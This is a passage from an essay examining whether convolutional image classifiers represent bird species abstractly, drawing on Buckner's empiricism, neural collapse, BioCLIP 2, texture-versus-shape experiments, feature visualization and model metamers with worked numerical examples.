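Strong tolerance guarantees a high geometric score. If turning a bird moves its average activations by no more than a tenth of the distance between the species, then u and v can differ by at most about 12°, and α is at least 0.98. But a high score does not guarantee strong tolerance. In the two-number layer that factorized pose, α is 1 because the species difference is the same for every pose, even though turning a jay around moved its activations three times as far as changing it into a sparrow. That layer is perfectly abstract by the geometric definition but not by Buckner's comparison of cats and dogs, because jays facing opposite ways are less alike than a jay and a sparrow facing the same way.

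A representation can also fail the geometric definition even when its class score is perfectly tolerant. Suppose a layer produces (1, −3) for a left-facing jay and (1, 3) for a right-facing one, but (−1, 3) for a left-facing sparrow and (−1, −3) for a right-facing one. The class vector (1, 0) gives every jay a score of 1 and every sparrow a score of −1. But the species difference is (2, −6) for birds facing left and (2, 6) for birds facing right, so α = (4 − 36)/40 = −0.8. A probe fitted only to left-facing birds would rely mostly on the second number and misclassify every right-facing bird. A classifier trained on both poses would not reveal this problem, because it could use the first number to classify every bird correctly.

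By Buckner's definition, a layer that lost all trace of pose would be highly abstract for naming species, but it would be a poor result by the standard of Bengio and his co-authors, who recommend separating the factors and keeping them. The two standards also conflict, though less sharply, in Lindsey and Issa's experiments, where training made the final layers better at keeping pose separate from the other factors but less invariant to it. Whether those layers became more abstract with respect to pose depends on whether abstraction means separation or invariance.

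Rectifiers are another point of tension. Buckner follows neuroscientists who attribute tolerance to the non-linear steps in visual processing. Yang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of very wide networks, a rectifier can't raise a positive α and generally lowers it. Suppose two units have these values before rectification:

| | Jay | Sparrow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing left | (1, 2) | (−1, 4) | (2, −2) |
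| Facing right | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, −2) |

The differences match, so α is 1. Replacing the negative values with zero changes the differences to (1, −2) and (2, −1), and α falls to 0.8. A step that helps a network tolerate variation can therefore make its class distinctions less consistent across conditions. This does not refute Buckner, because the theorem is about activations just before and after one rectifier, and later weights can realign the directions. The small ResNets contained rectifiers and still became more abstract with depth.

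The geometric definition adds another way a class can lack a pose, which is relevant to the argument about inspection. The direction that separates two species may have no pose, even while the layer represents each bird's pose.

### The regress objection

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's claim that convolutional networks abstract in the way the empiricists described, and argues that they therefore face an objection that the phenomenologist Edmund Husserl raised against the empiricists. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. We might explain what makes the first a resemblance in colour by pointing to other red things that the system has seen. But we then have to say in what respect those things resemble one another, and pointing to further resemblances only raises the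 same question again. Husserl noted that every object belongs to many "circles of similars" and that something has to distinguish one circle from another.

The charge of circularity is closely related. If two things are alike, they are alike in some respect, and that respect has to be the same in both. Similarity therefore presupposes identity, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor also argued, but not the reverse. Lopes concludes that a network built on similarity can represent only triangle-like things, never triangles as such.

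If the regress is raised as an objection to how a network sorts pictures, it seems to stop at the weights. Let a layer's first number be 1 for red things and 0 for green ones, and its second be 1 for triangles and 0 for squares. The red triangle is then (1, 1), the red square (1, 0) and the green triangle (0, 1). Weights of (1, 0) group the two red shapes, and weights of (0, 1) group the two triangles. The two respects, color and shape, are two lists of weights, and the network can compute either weighted sum without comparing the picture with any earlier one. Training on earlier pictures set the weights, but the network doesn't have to make a further comparison with those pictures to sort a new one.

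This reply is less successful at explaining where a concept comes from. The weights group red things together because people labelled them "red", and those people already had the concept. Some networks learn without labels, for example by giving similar activations to two altered copies of one photograph, but even then the training program specifies that both copies come from the same photograph. So Lopes's objection works against the claim that similarity alone explains the origin of concepts, but not against the claim that late layers tolerate changes in pose.

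### Whether tolerance amounts to a concept

Lopes's second complaint is that the finished network can't reason with its classes the way people reason with concepts. Someone who has the concept of a blue jay can think that no blue jay is a sparrow, or wonder whether the jay at the feeder is the one that came yesterday. A classifier can give two photographs high jay scores, but those scores don't indicate whether the photographs show the same bird. Lopes borrows a similar example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in which a network recognizes pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter as a category of similar pictures but doesn't represent him as an individual.

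His remedy is a two-part system. Statistical learning of the kind that convolutional networks perform would bring a representation close enough to a category to trigger a separate symbol, such as TRIANGLE. The symbol would belong to a language of thought, an inner code that can express identity, negation and "all" or "some". He recognizes that theorists could instead take the success of deep networks as a sign that his requirements for concepts are too strict. But he thinks they can only postpone the question, since many of them want to explain reasoning as well as recognition.

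Buckner had already limited his claim in 2018 to how an individual represents a category. He set aside concepts in the sense associated with the logician Gottlob Frege, which require agreement between people and objective standards of correctness. He can therefore accept that a tolerant representation is not yet a full concept. He also described the networks as models of one important component of intelligence, and said that others might need to be added.

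Buckner could also draw on his later work to reply. *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the first chapter of his book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), defends what he calls origin empiricism. This view holds that the mind's simple ideas come from experience, but it allows for inborn general faculties such as memory, imagination and reflection. He argues that critics who deny the empiricist these faculties mistake Locke and Hume for behaviourists. An empiricist could therefore add general machinery for keeping track of individuals or combining ideas. An inborn stock of specific concepts, triggered by experience, would conflict with the view, and Lopes's use of Fodor at least suggests such a stock.

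This reply limits how much of Buckner's view a convolutional classifier can support. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a critical commentary on Buckner's book, identifies two main claims in it. The first is that suitable deep networks can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties, and the second is that these networks conform closely to historical empiricists' proposals about the content and structure of the mind. The more Buckner attributes to additional faculties, the less a convolutional classifier accounts for. A network that names birds would then support his account of abstraction, but his accounts of the other faculties would need different evidence.

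### Whether every good classifier is abstract

Buckner's definition might also seem too broad. An accurate classifier's final answer is tolerant almost by definition, so any accurate classifier would count as abstract, whether or not it was a deep convolutional network.

Buckner accepts that networks with only three layers can classify triangles accurately, and that in principle such a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function. He argues for deep convolutional networks on grounds of efficiency. They use the same filters everywhere, connect each unit to only a few others and simplify the problem in stages, so they can learn to tolerate nuisance variation from ordinary photographs when a shallow network of practical size probably could not. He cites a calculation in which convolution makes detecting edges roughly 60,000 times more computationally efficient. He calls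 the gradual process transformational abstraction, and considers this process, rather than the resulting tolerance, to be distinctive.

If "abstract" means only "tolerant", then saying that a network recognizes jays in many poses because it represents them abstractly doesn't explain how it recognizes them. The network's transformations might explain it, and researchers can test this by checking how tolerance changes from one layer to the next. A classifier that stored a separate template for every pose and took the best match might give equally tolerant answers, but nothing before its last step would be abstract in Buckner's sense.

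## What represents a bird species inside a network

The third premise is that whatever represents a class inside the network has no particular size, pose or position. Whether this is true depends on what we count as the representation. For the blue jay, it might be the class vector, which turns late-layer activations into the jay score. It might also be the class mean, which is the average of the activations that photographs of jays produce, or the whole region those activations occupy. Or it might be the set of part, colour and texture detectors whose activations go into the score.

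### The jay score as a sum

Suppose a late layer has three units that detect a crest, a dark throat band and white wing bars. Each unit's activation is 1 if the part is visible and 0 otherwise. The class vector for the blue jay is (2.0, 1.5, 1.0).

| Photograph | Crest | Throat band | Wing bars | Jay score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Front view | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Rear view | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
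| All three parts visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

If every other species scores below 3.0 on the first two photographs, the network classifies the jay correctly from both sides. It doesn't need a unit that detects jays regardless of side, because either view can produce a high enough total.

The highest possible score is 4.5, and neither view reaches it, so the highest-scoring activations are not typical of jays in these photographs. A real jay in profile might show all three parts, in which case that pose would score highest even though the class vector contains no information about pose.

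Each weight in the class vector determines exactly how a feature affects the score. For example, hiding the throat band in the front view lowers the jay score by 1.5. But the network's answer depends on how the jay score compares with the others. The northern cardinal also has a crest, and if its class vector also gives the crest a weight of 2.0, a visible crest raises both scores equally and doesn't help separate the two species. Adding 5 to the crest weight of every species would change every class vector without changing any answer. A large weight therefore isn't enough to show that a feature helps the network recognize jays, and we have to compare it with the same feature's weights for other species.

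### The class mean and the class region

If front and rear views are equally common, the class mean is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Its score is 3.25, halfway between the scores of the two views, because the score is a weighted sum and the score of the mean therefore always equals the mean of the scores. But no photograph in the example shows half a throat band. The mean is a poor summary when the activations form two clusters instead of one. Male cardinals are red and females are mostly brown, so the mean for that species might also fall between two clusters.

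A feature can be prominent in the class mean but not in the class vector, or the reverse. Suppose we add a unit that detects eyes and another that detects red feathers. Nearly every photograph of a jay shows an eye, so the mean activation of the eye unit is close to 1, but its weight in the class vector may be 0 because other birds have eyes too. Jays have no red feathers, so the mean activation of the red unit is 0, but its weight may be −2 because red feathers make a jay less likely.

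The class region keeps the differences that the mean averages away. Activations from jay photographs fill only part of the region that the network labels "blue jay". If two points get that label, so does every point on the straight line between them, because the jay score's lead over each rival changes at a constant rate along the line. The network would therefore label (1, 0.5, 0.5) a jay even though no photograph produces it. The region also extends far beyond the activations of real photographs. If the scores have no added constants, multiplying a jay activation by ten multiplies the jay score's lead over every rival by ten, so the label stays the same.

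None of this shows what the units respond to. The front view would produce (1, 1, 0) even if the "crest" unit responded to anything blue and pointed. To find out, we have to study the detectors, some of which may respond to the background rather than to parts of the bird.

| Candidate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Class vector | How does each feature change the score? |
| Class mean | What activations does the class produce on average? |
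| Class region | How do members of the class differ, and which activations get the label? |
| Detectors | What in the photograph produces the activations? |

### Neural collapse

In networks that train for a long time, the class vector, mean and region can become nearly equivalent. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens after a network has learned to classify essentially all its training images correctly. Training usually continues past this point because the error function depends on how far the correct score leads the others, so there is still something to improve. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven collections of images, including ImageNet, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. They report that four things happened to the last-layer activations during this phase:

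- The activations of each class drew closer to the class mean, so within-class variation shrank towards zero.
- The class means, measured from the average over all classes, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
- The class vectors came to point in the same directions as these centred means, and matched them up to an overall change of scale.
- The network's answer came to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

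Subtracting the overall average from each class mean removes the mismatch between the means and the weights for eyes and red feathers. If every bird has an eye activation of 1, the overall average is also 1, and the jay's centred mean for that unit is 0. If a fifth of all the photographs activate the red unit, the overall average is 0.2 and the jay's centred mean is −0.2. Both centred means now agree in sign with the weights, which were zero for eyes and negative for red.

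For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred means approaches −1/(C − 1). With three species, the cosine is −0.5, and the means lie 120° apart. With the 200 species in the CUB collection, it is about −0.005, so every pair would be almost perpendicular. The arrangement of means in a fully collapsed network would therefore contain no information about which species look alike, since two nearly identical sparrow species would be as far apart as a sparrow and a pelican.

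The error function is one reason for the shrinkage. With only two classes, the cross-entropy error for an image whose correct class outscores the other by m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Two jay images with leads of 1 and 5 have errors of 0.31 and 0.007, which average 0.16. If both had a lead of 3, each error would be 0.049. For a given average lead, the error is lowest when all the jay images have the same lead, so training tends to remove variation that affects the scores.

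Variation perpendicular to all the class vectors doesn't affect the scores, so this pressure does not act on it. Papyan and colleagues also used weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. That may explain why the remaining variation shrank too, since there is no benefit to preserving differences the classifier doesn't use when the weights have to stay small.

Complete collapse would strongly support the third premise, because front and rear views of a jay would produce identical activations in the last layer, leaving no information about pose. But collapse is a trend during training, and small variations can still encode pose, as in the two-number layer where pose was shrunk by a factor of ten. Papyan and colleagues also measured the activations of training images, without augmentation. The network was trained on the same pictures hundreds of times, so those pictures could collapse to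 a point even if new photographs of the same species did not.

The bird networks of Branson and colleagues show how much a network's performance can differ between training and test images. When they trained a network on the CUB photographs alone, without pretraining on ImageNet, its training error fell almost to zero, but it named the species correctly in only 10.9% of whole test images. The pretrained version also reached a training error near zero and scored 57.0%. They did not measure collapse, but even if the first network had mapped all its training jays to a single point, it would have mapped most new jays elsewhere.

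### Variation within species in BioCLIP 2

A network that learns to name species can also preserve differences within each species. *BIOCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer, not a convolutional network, trained on 214 million images of organisms from about 952,000 taxa (species and other biological groups). A second network turns each taxon's name into a vector of 768 numbers. Training moves an image's activations closer to the vector for its own taxon and away from the others, so these text vectors serve as class vectors.

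BioCLIP 2 clusters images of each species fairly tightly. On NABirds, a collection of about 48,000 photographs of North American birds, a classifier using its features and one labelled photograph of each species was right 82.4% of the time. With features from the model BioCLIP 2 was trained from, accuracy was 42.7%. With five photographs per species, the figures were 92.4% and 68.2%.

Gu and colleagues then tested whether BioCLIP 2 still distinguished males from females, although its taxonomic labels do not include sex. They chose 81 bird species whose sexes look different. In one test, they trained a species classifier on the model's activations for females and applied it to males. In another, they trained a classifier to tell the sexes apart. As the model's training data grew from 1 million to 214 million images, performance improved on both tests, so sex interfered less with identifying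 species while also becoming easier to read from the activations. The same was true of age when they compared juveniles and adults.

This is possible if the model factorizes sex and age from species. Gu and colleagues measured this with a ratio much like W/V in Lindsey and Issa's measure, the share of the differences between variants that lies within the space spanned by the species:

ρ = ‖UᵀD‖² / ‖D‖².

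The columns of D are the differences between variants, U holds perpendicular directions that span the species prototypes, and the double bars denote overall size. Suppose the species differ only along the first of two directions. If males and females differ by (3, 4), then ρ is 9/25, or 0.36. If they differ by (0.5, 4), then ρ is about 0.015, and the sexes hardly differ along the direction that separates the species.

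ρ fell as the training data grew. The fall is more informative than a low value would be on its own, because random directions also give low values in a space with 768 dimensions. For three species, its expected ρ would be 3/768, or 0.4%. For 81 species it would be about 11%. For all 952,000 taxa the measure would probably be useless, since so many text vectors almost certainly span the whole space and leave no direction perpendicular to all of them. The result therefore concerns limited groups of species.

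Gu and colleagues also measured how well separated the variants were, using the Fisher discriminant ratio:

‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (σ_A² + σ_B²).

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of the two variants, and σ_A and σ_B are their spreads. The ratio rose with more training data, but its numerator and denominator both shrank. Suppose the male and female averages start 4 apart with a spread of 2 each, which gives 16/8 = 2. If they end up 2 apart with a spread of 0.5 each, the ratio is 4/0.5 = 8, so the sexes are easier to tell apart even though their averages are closer. So when Gu and colleagues write that variation within species is "preserved", they can't mean that its size stays the same.

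### Why one kind of network collapses and the other does not

Within-class variation shrank in both cases, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. But in BioCLIP 2, the differences between sexes and ages shrank more slowly than the variation around them.

Gu and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to the training objective. In an ordinary classifier, the class vectors are free weights, so training can spread them out evenly. BioCLIP 2 computes its text vectors from taxonomic names, which keeps them from spreading out evenly because related species share most of their classification, such as the family and the genus. Two-dimensional maps of the activations show Darwin's finches arranged roughly by beak size, although such maps can distort distances.

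Gu and colleagues also prove that if an image's activations differ from its species' text vector by a small amount δ, the change in their objective's error depends approximately only on the dot products of δ with the text vectors. The error therefore stays about the same when δ is perpendicular to all of them. This explains why training can leave such variation alone, but not why the variation becomes easier to read with more data, which they acknowledge they have not proved. The result can't explain the contrast by itself, because an ordinary classifier's error doesn't change with variation perpendicular to its class vectors either.

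They tried replacing the text vectors with free weights, and the model did worse on every benchmark. They attribute this to the difficulty of training a classifier with 952,000 classes, so the comparison does not show whether the free weights caused collapse.

The choice of layer probably explains little here, because both teams measured the activations that the network compares directly with its class or text vectors. The layer matters more when comparing neural collapse with the experiments that reconstructed photographs from AlexNet's layers. Papyan and colleagues studied the last layer before the class scores, and an earlier layer could keep information about pose even if the last layer lost it.

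Differences in the data are at least as plausible an explanation as the objective. Papyan and colleagues used equal numbers of images per class, and their collections had at most 1,000 classes. The means of C classes can all be separated by equal angles only if the layer has at least C − 1 dimensions, so BioCLIP 2's 768 dimensions are far too few for its 952,000 taxa. BioCLIP 2 was also trained for only 30 passes through its data, and the tests of sex and age used photographs from other collections.

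Some information about sex and age may also have come from ordinary captions. The model had learned from two billion captioned images before it was trained on organisms, and Gu and colleagues mixed some of these images back in to preserve its general knowledge. They used more of them in the larger training runs, so the growth in taxonomic data may not explain all of the improvement.

A typical bird classifier is closer than BioCLIP 2 to the networks that Papyan and colleagues studied. It distinguishes 200 species, its last layer may have 2,048 units, and it trains repeatedly on a few thousand photographs. We might therefore expect its training images to collapse at least partly. Still, BioCLIP 2 shows that a network can learn to name species without erasing the differences within them.

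### Detectors for red things

The units in the jay example are named after parts of a bird, such as "crest" and "throat band", but real units may be less specific. In *Aligned to the Object, not to the Image*, Guo and Farrell (2018) collected the 25 images that most activated a filter in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. The filter seemed tuned to red beaks, but it also responded strongly to red crowns, throats, napes, eyes and feet.

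Such a filter tolerates changes in pose because it doesn't distinguish between parts of the body. A bird may show a red throat from the front and a red nape from behind, and the filter responds to both. This could lead the network to confuse a species with a red beak and one with a red crown. One filter can't prove that convolutional networks lack awareness of parts, although Guo and Farrell presented it as proof. Another unit might respond to beaks of any colour, and a third might respond only when red and a beak occur in the same place. We also can't learn much about the filter's moderate activations from the 25 images that activate it most strongly. But the example shows that a unit in a late layer need not correspond to a part of a bird.

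Guo and Farrell addressed this by locating the parts first. Their program finds up to 15 body points, such as the crown, the belly and the tail, and draws a rectangle around each pair. It then rotates and rescales the rectangle so that the two points always land in the same places. Treating left and right versions as equivalent reduces the 105 possible pairs to 69. A separate ResNet-50 classifies the patches from each kind of pair, and a small network combines the results.

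On NABirds, Guo and Farrell reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for a plain ResNet-50. A version that added patches around single points reached 89.2% on CUB. Alignment may not account for the whole gain, because a system with dozens of networks usually outperforms a single one. A classifier can evidently identify most birds without seeing the whole bird, since the patch from belly to crown was enough to name 79.6% of the CUB test birds. The patch between the two legs was enough to name only 15.7%.

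Branson and colleagues had separated the effects of alignment more directly, using true part locations and one region at a time. Accuracy was 65.2% when they only shifted the image to centre the bird's head, and 74.8% when they also rotated and rescaled it. The network's features were therefore still sensitive enough to rotation and scale that correcting for both raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

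The version of the network trained on CUB alone gained more, going from 10.9% on whole images to 54.7% on aligned heads, while the pretrained version went from 57.0% to 78.6%. Some of the gain must come from cropping out the background and enlarging the head, but the comparison suggests that a few thousand photographs are too few for a network to learn much tolerance to pose from scratch.

Tolerance in the late layers may also have a drawback. For whole, unaligned photographs, Branson and colleagues got 57.3% from AlexNet's late layers and 42.4% from earlier ones. For aligned heads, the last convolutional layer did better than the fully connected layers after it. Alignment had already removed most of the variation in pose, so the final layers' extra tolerance no longer made up for the spatial detail they lose.

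### Classifying from small patches

Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, average each feature map over all positions before computing the class scores. If hᵢ is the list of activations at position i, w is the class vector and there are N positions, then apart from any constant the score is

s = w · (h₁ + … + h_N)/N = (w · h₁ + … + w · h_N)/N.

The score for the whole photograph is therefore the average of separate scores for each position. In ResNet-50, the activations at one position depend on most or all of the photograph, so they could in principle reflect the arrangement of the whole bird.

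In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets, networks in which the activations at each position depend only on a small patch of the image. A BagNet can detect a crest or a patch of barred feathers, but not that the crest is at the opposite end of the bird from the tail. Rearranging the patches would not change the score if no features were cut. Brendel and Bethge reported that BagNets still classified ImageNet photographs surprisingly well. This shows that the task doesn't require a model of an object's overall form, though ordinary networks may still learn one.

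### Texture and shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2019 that ImageNet-trained networks rely mainly on texture, while people rely on shape. They used a program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of an airplane with the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture, and people tended to name the one that supplied the shape. If that result holds for birds, a network might represent a jay mostly by its feather patterns.

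*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises several objections to the experiment. The "texture" images also contained colours and pieces of outline from the second object. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so a network that averages over positions received evidence for the texture from more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. More generally, a network's choice between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much it depends on either one in an ordinary photograph.

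They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 broad categories and tested 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. They cut the image into a grid and shuffled the tiles, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

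The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each network's or group's accuracy on unaltered images. CLIP is a vision transformer trained on images paired with text, and the other networks are convolutional.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
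| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not on texture, and that better training reduces this reliance. The two versions of ResNet-50 support the second claim well because they share an architecture but have very different results on the 6 × 6 shuffle.

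The comparison between shape and texture is less secure because the alterations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that relied on both equally would probably perform worse after the shuffle. The shuffle also creates artificial edges between tiles. However, in further tests that removed two kinds of information at once, networks did better with only shape than with only texture, which supports the paper's conclusion.

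The 3 × 3 shuffle is the most relevant test of whether a network needs the object's overall form. It scattered the parts of each object, yet ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83.2% of its accuracy and people kept 96.5% of theirs. Large pieces are therefore enough to identify these objects. The network may still represent the whole object, since people certainly know how birds and airplanes fit together and they also identified the shuffled images.

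Distinguishing bird species may also require different features from distinguishing broad categories. An airplane and a knife have very different outlines, but many birds have similar outlines and differ in the colour and pattern of their feathers. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and networks trained on medical images relied more on colour. They did not test a bird classifier, but one might similarly depend on plumage more than their general results suggest.

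### A class without a pose

A jay score might not specify a pose because the network has a model of the whole bird that applies from any angle, including how the parts fit together and which of them can be visible at once. But the score could also be just a sum of responses to separate parts. In the example with three units, the score rises whenever another part appears, even if the parts are in the wrong places or no single view could show them all.

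The evidence favours a representation somewhere between a complete model of the bird and an unordered list of features. BagNets and the single-patch results show that a classifier can succeed without the whole bird, and the red filter shows that a unit may not even distinguish one body part from another. But the 6 × 6 shuffle damaged some networks' performance so much that they must depend on how features fit together within a part. InceptionV1's circuit for dogs is also sensitive to which side of the head the neck is on. A network could produce all of these results without representing how the whole animal fits together in three dimensions.

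The third premise is therefore true of the class vector, but only because a list of weights has no pose, whatever features it weights. The class region has no single pose either, because it contains jays in many poses. Neither fact implies that the detectors are insensitive to pose.

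## Why tolerant features are hard to inspect

The fourth premise of the argument was that people inspect features using pictures, and that a picture of a bird has to show it at a particular size, in a particular pose and position. A unit that tolerates changes in all three would respond about equally strongly to many different images, so a single image doesn't show which of its properties the unit responds to.

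For example, two units might each receive a row of six pixels with values from 0 to 9. The first unit's activation is the value of the third pixel, and the second unit's activation is the largest value in the row. The row 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 gives both units their highest possible activation, so it doesn't show that the second unit tolerates changes in position. The row 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 does show this, because the first unit's activation drops to 0 while the second's stays at 9.

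The word "feature" can make the problem look deeper than it is because it has two meanings. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for a component of the network, such as a unit or a direction in activation space, and for the property of the input that the component encodes. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. A vehicle has no size or pose, whether or not its content is abstract, just as the word "jay" has no wings. The fourth premise is about content, which, unlike a picture, can leave a bird's pose unspecified.

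### Displaying a first-layer filter

The edge filter with the weights −1, 0 and +1 doesn't have this problem. Each weight applies to one pixel, so we can display the weights themselves as a picture, with a dark pixel, a grey one and a bright one. If w is the list of weights and x is a patch of the image, the filter's response is

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two lists. Among patches with the same overall size ‖x‖, the response is highest when x points in the same direction as w. The picture of the weights is therefore also the patch that activates the filter most. It determines the response to every other patch too, by multiplication and addition, so one picture describes the filter completely.

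A late unit's weights apply to the activations of earlier units, so displaying them would not give a recognizable picture. Because of the rectifiers and pooling in between, the unit's response to one image also doesn't determine its response to another. Both problems would exist even for a late unit that responded to jays in only one pose, so late features are harder to display than early ones partly because they are further from the pixels, regardless of their tolerance.

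### Feature visualization

Feature visualization computes a picture for units whose weights don't provide one. A program searches for the image x that maximizes

a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The program typically starts from random noise. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the total, and the program moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases it. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

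A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 9, 0, 9 has a total variation of 27, while 0, 0, 9, 9 has a total variation of 9. The penalty therefore favours smooth areas over fine speckle.

The result can mix parts from several views. Let F be how strongly a picture shows the front of a jay and B how strongly it shows the back, and suppose the picture has a fixed amount of contrast to divide between them, so that F² + B² = 1. Three units that all respond equally to the two pure views would lead the search to different pictures:

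| How the unit combines the views | One view only | Even mixture (F = B = 0.71) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adds them, F + B | 1 | 1.41 |
| Takes the larger | 1 | 0.71 |
| Mutual inhibition, the size of F − B | 1 | 0 |

The search produces a bird that is half front and half back for the unit that adds, and a single view for the other two. Which view appears may depend on the starting noise. The single view looks natural, but it makes the unit appear to respond to only one pose.

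The jay score in the previous section was of the first kind, since a picture with all three parts scored higher than either the front or the rear view. In networks that average over positions, a picture with a crest at every position will also score higher than a picture with one crest, so the search may fill the frame with crests.

### Images that produce the same activations

Another way to study what image information a layer discards is to look for different images that produce the same activations. The idea comes from research on colour. *MAME* (2025) explains that lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to people, and such pairs are called metamers.

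A layer that only computes weighted sums always has metamers if it has fewer units than the image has pixels. Suppose two units receive three pixels and compute x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃. An image with two bright ends (3, 0, 3) and one with a bright middle (0, 3, 0) both produce the activations (3, 3).

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for real networks. They recorded the activations a that a natural image produced at one stage of a network. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels to minimize

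‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖,

where a′ is the list of activations that the new image produced. They kept only images that matched the original far better than random pairs of photographs match each other and that received the same label from the network. People then saw each image, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories by clicking on an icon. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

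The experiments covered ten vision networks, including ResNet-50, with about twenty people in each experiment. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals. For every network, people recognized metamers from later stages less often, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last stages. Many of these late-stage images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern. Each network still classified its own metamers as accurately as the natural images.

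Metamers of late layers can look like noise, and tolerance to pose explains this poorly. If a layer had discarded only a bird's size, pose and position, we would expect its metamers to show birds of other sizes in other poses. The experiments on late layers also showed that they still carry information about pose, and a good metamer reproduces nearly all the activations that carry it. The metamers must therefore differ from photographs in many other ways that have little effect on the layer's activations.

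Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions from late layers are consistent with this, because their second network had also learned what photographs usually look like. A search that starts from noise has nothing to steer it towards natural images. Feather and colleagues left out any penalty for unnatural images in their main experiments because it would have hidden the difference they wanted to measure. When they added a smoothness penalty for AlexNet, people recognized more of the metamers, but still far fewer than natural images.

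They also tried several changes to the networks:

- Networks trained without labels had late metamers that were about as hard to recognize.
- Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help.
- Adversarial training helped considerably. This method adds small changes to the training images, calculated to mislead the network, and trains it to give the original label anyway. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect.
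- A version of AlexNet that smoothed its feature maps before shrinking them had more recognizable metamers at intermediate stages, but showed little improvement at the last ones.

In every network tested, metamers from late stages remained less recognizable than natural images.

Other networks also failed to recognize most metamers generated from the late stages of standard networks. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people and other networks largely recognized the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the variation a network ignores is peculiar to that network, and that recognizing objects doesn't require ignoring it. However, the search matches activations only approximately and may not find a representative sample of a network's metamers. The images are also very unlike anything in the training data, so they don't show that the network's response to a photograph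 of a jay depends on anything strange.

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested whether invariances are peculiar to individual networks by matching the activations of several networks with one image. They adjusted the image for ten steps with one network, then ten with the next, for 40,000 steps in total. Late-stage metamers from a single network were still unrecognizable, but those from four convolutional networks were recognizable, as were those from a group of adversarially trained convolutional networks. Metamers from four vision transformers were not recognizable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them.

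Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks rather than people. Feather and colleagues found that recognition by other networks correlates with recognition by people, so this is a reasonable but incomplete substitute. If the result holds for people, the features that convolutional networks share are easier to recognize than the full set in any one network. Part of the difficulty of inspecting a network would then come from incidental details of its design and training, since the shared features are presumably the ones most useful for naming objects in many poses.

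### When the network ignores changes that matter

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that networks can also be invariant to changes that would lead a person to give the image a different label. They built a network that can run exactly backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, where the first 1,000 are the class scores and the rest don't affect the answer. They then combined one image's class scores with another image's unused numbers and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, the score is s = x₁ − x₂, and the unused number is n = x₁ + x₂. Image A is (5, 1), with s = 4 and n = 6. Image B is (10, 12), with s = −2 and n = 22. Combining A's score with B's unused number and running the network backwards gives (13, 9), which looks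 much more like B but has the same score as A.

Combined ImageNet photographs also looked like the photograph that supplied the unused numbers, although all 1,000 scores came from the other photograph. The network was a reasonably good classifier, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for the 19-layer VGG and 24.7% for ResNet-50. The team also adjusted images by gradient descent until a ResNet-152 gave them nearly the same scores as a photograph of something else, so the problem isn't specific to networks that can be run backwards.

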